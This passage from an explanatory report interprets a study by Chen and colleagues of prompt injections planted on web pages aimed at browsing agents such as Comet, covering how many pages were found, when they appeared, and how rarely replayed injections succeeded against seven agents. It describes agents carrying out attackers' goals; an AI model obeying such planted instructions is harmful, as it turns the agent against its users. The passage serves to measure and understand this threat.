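These are counts of pages, not victims. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the agent followed the injections or who wrote them, and some may have been jokes or researchers' tests. Of the distinct injections they could date, 44% first appeared in the last three months of 2025. Comet became free to everyone at the start of that period, and researchers were publishing one attack after another, so some of the peak may come from curious people trying the attacks.

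Most of the injections also rarely worked, at least against newer models. When replayed unchanged against seven agents, they achieved their goal in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. At a rate of 1%, agents that read each of the 32,187 pages once, with no detector or other safeguard, would have carried out the attacker's goal about 320 times. The true number could be much lower, because the live agent's detectors had flagged these pages, or higher, because the agents of 2025 ran on older models and many people may have opened the same page.
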